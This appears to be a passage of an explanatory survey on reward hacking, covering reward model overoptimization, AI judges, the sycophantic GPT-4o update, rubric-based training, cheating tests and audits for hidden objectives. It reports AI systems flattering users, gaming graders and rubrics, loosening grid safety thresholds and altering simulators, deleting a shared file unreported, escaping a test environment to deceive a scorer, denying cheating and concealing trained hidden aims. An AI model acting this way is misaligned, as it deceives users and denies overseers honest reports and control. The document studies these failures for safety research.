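The second version of Arena-Hard uses newer judges, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5, and newer reference models. It reports creative writing separately from hard prompts and can adjust its results for style, so that a model gains less from how its answers look. These changes make the benchmark a better measure of ordinary models, but they did not stop useless outputs from scoring well.

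In the 2026 experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, nobody wrote such outputs by hand. Some policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring also earned high marks from the gold judge, which at first looked like a solution to reward hacking. When the researchers read more than 100 of one policy's outputs, they found that it consistently failed to do what users had asked, in a way that the judges rewarded. This policy, based on the eight-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, scored 89.6% on the new benchmark's creative writing prompts with GPT-4.1 as judge, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5.

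The result also shows that using a different judge can fail as a safeguard. The training judge was a small Qwen model, the gold judge was an OpenAI open-weight model, and the benchmark used GPT-4.1 with different prompts and with comparisons instead of grades. All three judges rated the outputs highly. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and policies based on two other language models did not reach the same level on the benchmark. But another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, even with the adjustment for style.

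AI judges can also mislead when nobody is optimizing against them. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared literature reviews written by people and by AI systems. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but an AI judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. On the usual chess scale, that gap means a human draft would win about one comparison in 280,000. The same judge was moderately good at assessing whether a review covered the expected papers, and its scores on that measure correlated with the experts' at 0.55.

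AI judges are more reliable on narrow questions with explicit criteria. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), expert annotators agreed with an AI judge on 98.4% of safety judgments and 84.8% of judgments about how proactive a response was. The roughly 91% agreement in *SciIntBench* also came from a fixed set of criteria. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) reports weak agreement among AI judges that assessed responses before and after correction. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from −0.01 to 0.45, depending on the dataset and the models. A good result for one judge on one task is therefore little reason to trust AI judges on other tasks.

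Research papers often give readers too little information to tell which case they are looking at. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers use AI judges for summarization, safety alignment and data labeling, and finds no standard or transparent practice. Researchers typically adjust the judge and its prompt, score everything, and report how well the scores correlate with a reference metric they chose. In safety work, they often reduce complicated ideas of harm to a yes-or-no judgment. The review does not count how many papers follow these practices. It proposes that researchers answer 45 questions in print, including what their criteria miss and what harm a wrong result could do.

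### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case from a product release is the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

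OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. They cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

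To see how changing the weights can do this, suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The total reward is a weighted average of the primary signal and user feedback.

| Answer | Primary signal | User feedback | Total, feedback weight 0.3 | Total, feedback weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
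| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The frank answer scores higher overall when feedback has a weight of 0.3 and lower when the weight is 0.5. The order changes at a weight of 0.4/1.1, or about 0.36. The frank answer always scores higher on the primary signal, so checking that signal alone would not reveal the problem. Optimization magnifies the change. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and the KL penalty coefficient is 0.05, the best policy at a weight of 0.3 is frank about four times as often as it flatters. At 0.5 it flatters about 20 times as often as it is frank, but the reward curve would rise in both cases.

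Before release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's usual offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had research under way on related problems.

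OpenAI then had to choose between favourable numbers and the testers' impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The favourable numbers were also less independent of the training signal than they appeared. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, the same kind of ratings that made the model flattering in training will also favour it in the test.

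The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that the release checks missed the problem, since the company had little reason to invent a failure of its own, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. The update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company said that each change may have contributed, and called this an "early assessment". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad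 effect. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the feedback signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It also planned to let some users try certain updates early and give direct feedback, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Most importantly, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to stop a launch, and that it would act on testers' impressions even when the A/B tests looked good.

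## What limits on optimization and better reward models can achieve

Developers can treat reward model error as an engineering problem by limiting how hard they optimize, combining several reward models, collecting new labels as the policy changes, or using rewards that are easier to check. Researchers have measured how much most of these remedies help, and in several cases have found errors that the remedies do not fix.

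### KL penalties and early stopping

The most common limit on optimization is the KL penalty, which penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At any given distance, the penalized policies had a higher proxy score but no higher gold score. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings.

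A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization can also prevent much of the improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to stop the gold score from declining when they trained against a single reward model with noisy labels. The final policy was significantly worse than one trained with a weaker penalty and a better reward signal.

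Developers would like to know in advance how strong the penalty should be. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that if a policy optimizes a proxy r̃ perfectly under a penalty λ, the gain in true reward r* is

Cov₀(r*, e^(r̃/λ)) / E₀[e^(r̃/λ)]

where both terms are averages over the starting policy. The formula has the same form as the earlier condition for when optimization increases sycophancy. A developer with trustworthy ratings for a sample of the starting policy's outputs could use it to estimate, before any training, whether a given penalty would help or do harm.

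The estimate typically needed fewer than a thousand outputs per prompt, but it needed more when the penalty was weak, because a few high-scoring outputs then dominated the average. The tests used reward model scores, and collecting a thousand human ratings per prompt would be very expensive. The formula also describes perfect optimization, meaning the largest possible gain in score at each divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while reinforcement learning and DPO fell well short.

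### When a KL penalty gives no protection

A KL penalty limits how much probability a policy can shift between outputs, but it doesn't limit how badly the reward model overrates them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the penalty's value depends on how common extreme errors are. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is the reward model's error. The error is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

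e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

If a reward model's error is heavy-tailed, the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows. Financial returns are a familiar heavy-tailed example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

If the score is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score by any amount at almost no KL cost. To do so, it picks a high threshold t, raises the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, and makes all other outputs slightly less likely. Outputs above the threshold score at least t, so the average score rises by roughly c or more. The KL cost is approximately

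(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(U > t)]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost approaches zero as the threshold rises.

As an invented example, suppose that all outputs are equally good and the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, for t of 1 or more. With c = 10, the results are:

| Threshold | Share of outputs above it | Gain in average score | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
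| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.002 |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 15 | 0.00003 |

In the last row, the policy writes an output that the reward model vastly overrates once in a million attempts and otherwise behaves almost exactly as before. Its average score is 15 points higher, but its outputs are no better. If the errors had the same variance but followed a normal distribution, the same gain would require at least 150 nats.

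By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit, as long as true value has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice by examining two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling-7B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling-7B to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling-7B on random tokens. They also searched for text that would get the highest possible score from Starling-7B. If 1% of a policy's outputs were the best text they found, its divergence would be about 13 nats, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03 points.

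These results suggest that extreme errors were not a practical danger for those two reward models. But the search could cover only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible token sequences, and future reward models might behave differently. The theorem shows only that exploitative policies exist, and training may not find them. Developers could rule out this kind of failure by capping the reward, but that can introduce a new error. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to make a huge gain larger or a huge loss smaller.

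The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because a reward model's errors usually depend on the kind of output. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad outputs exactly right, but adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to those within one standard deviation of average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet a score above 6 is over a million times as likely to come from a mediocre, overrated output as from an excellent one, and under extreme selection the average true value falls back to zero.

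Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward decline even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Ensembles and cautious scoring

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models and combines the results. This helps when the reward models make different mistakes, as equally accurate ones often do. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then tried three ways of combining their scores. One was a plain average. Another used the lowest of the five scores, and the third subtracted a multiple of the variance from the average, so that disagreement lowered the score. The following scores are invented:

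| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 4.0 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| B | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Only one reward model overrates response A, but that is enough for A to win on the average. Both cautious methods choose B.

The team used a reward model with seven billion parameters as the gold model and tested both clean labels and noisy ones, with 25% reversed to imitate disagreement among people. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 outputs, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never declined with either cautious method, but it did with plain averaging when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced the decline, and adding a KL penalty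 of 0.01 removed it entirely without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large. Ensembles also helped when the reward models were larger or had more data, so developers can combine these improvements.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons instead of labels from a gold model and reached a less optimistic conclusion. Reward scores have an arbitrary zero point, so taking the lowest of several scores means little if each reward model uses a different baseline. To address this, they first added a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

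They then compared ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained language model with ensembles whose members came from separately pretrained ones. In best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the starting policy at these rates:

| Reward used for selection | Preferred to the starting policy |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
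| Ensemble, same pretrained model | 87.3% |
| Ensemble, separately pretrained models | 90.0% |

Reinforcement learning sometimes lowered the larger reward model's score even as the training objective rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with separately pretrained ensembles. Because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, the team also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those data, as a judge. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking, which suggests that an evaluator trained on the same comparisons can share the ensemble's mistakes.

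Even the most varied reward model ensembles failed when all their members favoured the same feature. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summarization models trained for quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied more from the original post. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

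Reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about close cases in familiar text, so the variance of their scores is a useful warning for such text. But far from the training data, they may all extrapolate in the same direction. In the earlier example of answer length, five reward models trained on answers of 100 to 200 words could learn almost the same linear increase in score with length. They would all give an 800-word answer a very high score, and a cautious scoring rule would have no disagreement to penalize.

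Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for ensembles that use the average score. As the number n of independently trained reward models grows, the result approaches that of training on their shared average, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If each reward model has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 and all of them overrate an output by 0.5, averaging 100 models reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to 0.1, but the shared error is still 0.5.

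### Retraining on fresh labels

Developers can also correct the reward model as the policy changes. They train the policy for a while, collect comparisons of its new outputs, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues consider this preferable to relying on a fixed reward model, and they estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

where R is the gain in true reward and d is the square root of the KL divergence. If k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k, each round gains

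(d/k) · [a − b·log(d/k)]

Multiplying by k and using log(d/k) = log d − log k gives a total of

d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

which exceeds the gain from a single round by b·d·log k. With the invented values a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 10, close to the peak for a single round, the formula gives:

| Rounds | Distance per round | Total gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
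| 8 | 1.25 | 9.3 |

The derivation assumes that distances add up across rounds, which Gao and colleagues infer from how divergence grew during their training runs. It also assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which requires each new reward model to be as reliable on the current policy's outputs as the first one was on the starting policy's. This may not hold, because better outputs can be harder to compare, as they were in OpenAI's summarization project. The formula must also fail when rounds are very short, because it gives unrealistic gains at small distances. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula with repeated rounds.

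The Atari experiments support updating the reward model with new feedback, since lasting reward hacking appeared there only after the researchers stopped providing it. But new labels correct only the mistakes that labelers can see. Labelers who cannot see the error messages an assistant hides would teach each new reward model the same mistake. New feedback can also add bias, as users' ratings may have done in the GPT-4o update.

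### Checkable rewards

For some tasks, a program can check the result directly. Developers can run unit tests on code, compare a math answer with the known solution, or use a proof checker to verify each step of a proof. These checks don't require predicting human opinion, so a confident tone or a flattering comment doesn't raise the score.

But Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that these checks are narrow. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a careful derivation. A program that has memorized the expected outputs can pass the same tests as one that solves the problem, and an AI agent with access to the files might rewrite the tests. A proof checker is much stricter because it examines every step, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem.

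Adding hidden tests or blocking access to the test files makes particular exploits harder. But the reward still covers only what the tests measure, so code can pass every test and still be insecure or impossible to maintain.

### Written rubrics

Many questions in medicine and science have no single answer that a program can check. Developers increasingly grade answers to such questions with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met. This reward is easier to inspect than a single overall score, but both the judge and the rubric can be wrong.

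In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources of error. They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the results against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three checkers rejected.

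| Training judge | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was therefore false. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the score of the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weaker judge made about seven times as many. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or discussed a related subject instead of the required point.

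The stronger judge did not solve the problem with the rubrics themselves. On medical questions, the three checkers preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

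One likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including content such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, responses grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The study did not test whether different weights would have prevented this, and it used one training run per setup. AI judges also made the overall comparisons, so the results may not match what doctors or patients would prefer.

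Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to choose when to stop training without using outside judges. They sample answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the checkers' rubric score peaked, while the training judge's own score kept rising until the end or almost the end. But the gap only tracks how well the policy satisfies the rubric, so it cannot detect problems that the rubric leaves out.

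*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true reward plus bias plus random noise, and reward hacking as growth in the bias. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make such biases harder to exploit by ignoring a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step. Ignoring 30% to 50% of them worked best and kept the score on the full rubric close to that of ordinary training. Dropping criteria makes the reward less predictable but can't add a missing criterion. If nearly all the criteria reward extra content, a random half usually will too.

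*RubricArmor* (2026) looks for criteria missing from a rubric before training begins. It simulates how a policy might exploit the rubric, then fixes the weaknesses it finds. Other methods update the rubric during training but can respond only to behaviour the policy has already shown. A simulation could find some problems earlier, but only those that appear in the simulation.

### Whether limited optimization is enough

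These results support the view that limited optimization and regular retraining work well enough for many current uses. Coste and colleagues conclude that cautious ensembles can effectively counter overoptimization, and OpenAI's moderately optimized summarization models produced summaries that people preferred to human-written ones. With these methods, an imperfect reward model is good enough if it stays accurate until the developer next corrects it.

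In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a fixed objective becomes dangerous as AI systems become more capable. Their example is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The reward rises along with the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could forbid these tricks but could not list every other trick in advance.

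In their mathematical model, a designer has a true reward r* for every outcome, and an agent that knows its environment chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward r̂. They define a catastrophe as any result below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best result from a policy that reflects no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes, such as that of an untrained robot that falls over and does no harm. The lower baseline is the result of a capable agent maximizing a reward unrelated to what anyone wants.

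Their main theorem gives the minimum information about r* that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. D grows with the gap between the safety threshold and the lower baseline. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy must identify enough safe outcomes that at least one probably will be.

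For example, D is about 4 bits if the threshold is 0.5 and the lower baseline, including an allowance for its variability, is 0.001. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits about the designer's preferences. A comparison between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need billions of comparisons, far more than the tens of thousands in OpenAI's summarization project. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could actually require millions or billions of terabytes.

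The same paper also proves a result in favour of limited optimization. Suppose some harmless policies are better than others, and the agent receives a KL penalty for moving away from a harmless starting policy. Then for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some level of optimization do better than the harmless baseline. The theorem does not identify the right level of optimization or show that a particular reward model would work, and the improvement could be tiny. But it supports the approach practitioners already use, so the two positions disagree mainly about what happens as capabilities grow.

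The catastrophe theorem depends on several strong conditions. One is that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is unrealistic, because reward models are useful only because human preferences generalize. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes with the same value, and p becomes the probability of reaching a group rather than a single outcome. A broad group, such as "the grid keeps working much as it does now", might be reachable almost every time. With p close to 1, a few bits of information could be enough.

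Marklund and colleagues reply that a group may be no easier to reach than a single outcome. They show this for an environment without randomness in which every outcome in a group is equally attainable. That assumption is the weakest step in applying the theorem to real systems, because it excludes broad groups that an agent can nearly always reach somehow. The theorem also assumes that what the designer wants is unrelated to which outcomes are possible, but people develop their preferences in the world where they make choices.

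The objective must also depend only on outcomes and stay fixed after the agent learns about its environment. A reward model that scores an assistant's replies can penalize a bad method directly, and retraining changes the objective. Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective produced by current industrial training. But they acknowledge that released models with frozen weights do not explicitly maximize such an objective, and they suggest continual updating as a possible solution that still needs study.

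The theorem is therefore a reason not to give a very capable agent a fixed objective and unlimited freedom to pursue it, but it doesn't show how likely catastrophe is under current methods. The experiments that support limited optimization are also limited evidence, because they mostly used small models on tasks where mistakes did little harm. Retraining can correct a mistake only after someone has noticed it. People can read a model's bad summaries and label them as bad, but if an agent quietly loosens the safety thresholds on an electricity grid, they might not notice a problem until there is a blackout.

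## When a score is evidence, and what other evidence alignment needs

A high reward score supports the claim that a system is aligned only so far as aligned systems are likelier than misaligned ones to get it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

P(A | H) / P(M | H) = [P(A) / P(M)] · [P(H | A) / P(H | M)]

Here A means that the system is aligned, M that it is misaligned, and H that its score is high. The score affects the odds only through the last factor, the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, a high score does not change the odds.

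In an invented example, someone initially gives a system a 50% chance of being aligned. Before anyone optimizes against the reward model, an aligned system has a 0.8 chance of a high score and a misaligned one has a 0.2 chance. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a high score raises the probability of alignment to 80%. Developers then train both kinds of system on the score until nearly all of them score highly. The chances rise to 0.99 and 0.97, and the ratio falls to 1.02.

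| | High score if aligned | High score if misaligned | Probability of alignment after a high score | Probability of alignment after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| After optimization | 0.99 | 0.97 | 50.5% | 25% |

Even with a different starting belief, the score is weak evidence in the second case. Someone who started out 90% confident would move to 97% in the first case but only to 90.2% in the second.

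Højmark and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reward-seeking models. With such models, they argue, a good score on an alignment evaluation "no longer separates" aligned models from ones that will generalize poorly. In their example from a late o3 checkpoint, the user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. If the grader had rewarded odd numbers, the same model would have appeared to follow the user's instruction.

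### What a score can still show

Reward scores do provide some evidence about alignment, even after optimization. In the example, a low score at that stage cuts the probability of alignment from 50% to 25%, because misaligned systems are three times as likely as aligned systems to score low. But only 2% of systems do, so the developer rarely learns anything from the check.

A low score can also come from a fault in the reward model. Suppose the reward model scores flattery too highly, so after training 97% of misaligned systems score high but only 90% of aligned ones do. A high score then lowers the probability of alignment slightly, from 50% to 48%, and a low score raises it to 77%. It is therefore sensible to read the outputs when a score is low. Garbled or unfinished text is easy to recognize, and so is a good answer that the reward model has underrated.

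Scores also provide some evidence about outputs when nobody has used those scores for selection or training. In the earlier noise model, the highest score among 1,000 outputs was about twice that output's true quality. If a developer instead averages the scores of 1,000 outputs drawn at random, the independent errors mostly cancel, and the average is typically off by about 0.03 points. A bias that affects all the outputs, such as higher scores for longer answers, does not cancel. Even so, a reward model that was not used to produce a policy is an easy and reasonable first check on it.

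### Blind comparisons and second reward models

Blind human comparisons of the final policy's outputs with an earlier version's are the most direct check on whether optimization has gone past the point where the reward model is reliable. They test the outputs that optimization actually found, and they need fewer judgments than training a reward model. With 100 independent comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large drop in quality. Detecting a 53% win rate takes well over a thousand comparisons.

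Blind comparison is subject to the errors of the people who do it. For example, readers in the study of misleading arguments approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF than before. The comparison is better evidence if the evaluators have something the original labelers lacked, such as an answer key, a full log of what an agent did, or an afternoon instead of three minutes. They should also be able to report problems they were not asked about, since some of GPT-4o's testers sensed a problem that no measurement covered.

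A second reward model, trained on separate comparisons from separate labelers, can check far more outputs than people can. The more errors it shares with the first model, the weaker the evidence its approval provides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it approves 90% of good outputs and 20% of the bad outputs that the first model wrongly approved. If an output is equally likely to be good or bad before this check, the second model's approval raises the probability that it is good to 82%. Now suppose that the second model always repeats three quarters of the first model's errors and approves 20% of the remaining bad outputs. It then approves 80% of the bad outputs overall, and its approval raises the probability to only 53%.

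Three quarters is not a pessimistic assumption, because the *SciIntBench* figures imply that Claude Opus 4.7 shared at least that proportion of GPT-5.5's disagreements with human annotators. Those figures come from ordinary responses, however, not optimized ones. Disagreement between two reward models is more useful than agreement because it shows which outputs people should read.

### Behavioural tests kept out of training

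Human comparisons and second reward models evaluate a system's outputs on familiar kinds of prompt. To learn how the system behaves in situations that its training reward did not cover, developers need to test it in those situations.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Its reward hacking test measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks the agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

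| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures are better evidence than a training reward because an outside company, Gray Swan, produced them and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The large differences are informative, but the small ones may not be. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could easily be due to chance. As Faisal notes, Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

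A count of cheating includes only the cases that someone detects. NIST, the US standards agency, had human reviewers confirm every case in its study of past evaluations, but warned that its tool could have missed others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) considers both human inspection and AI judges unreliable for detecting cheating, and instead plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives dependable counts for the planted loopholes, but an agent may still find others.

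Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, cheating can also make a capability test misleading, because a model may appear to have solved a hard problem when it has exploited the task.

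Results also depend heavily on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' submissions to copy, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A low cheating rate for a model working alone is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a team.

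Something similar had already happened outside a controlled study. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the translations suggested that it recognized the test 16% of the time, although it never mentioned this in its output. The figure was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1% in real conversations with users. Recognizing a test doesn't prove that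 a model acts differently in it, but it means developers can't assume the model will behave the same way elsewhere.

### Audits for hidden objectives

An alignment audit looks for aims that a model's ordinary behaviour may not reveal. In the best-known test of this approach, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built a model whose aim was to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. A reward score is particularly bad at exposing this aim.

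They first trained a language model on synthetic documents that described dozens of supposed errors in the reward models used for RLHF, such as scoring recipes higher when they included chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that training had never rewarded it for exploiting, so it had apparently learned the general aim rather than just a list of tricks. The team also trained it to conceal that aim when questioned.

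Four teams then investigated the model for worrying behaviour without knowing its aim or how it had been trained. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send it prompts and read the replies, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. They also found prompts that got around the concealment. One such technique is to have the model write the user's next message, because a model trained to conceal something when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

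This is good evidence that an audit can find an aim that a high score would have hidden, since a model built to exploit reward models would naturally score well. It is weaker evidence about which kind of access matters, because there were only four teams, and the one with the least access may also have been less skilled or less lucky. The auditors also had an advantage they might not have with a real model, because the training data contained documents about the errors the model exploited.

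In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator to repeat the exercise many times. They gave each of 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

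The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. One tool that pushed this activity towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models claimed to have faults they did not have.

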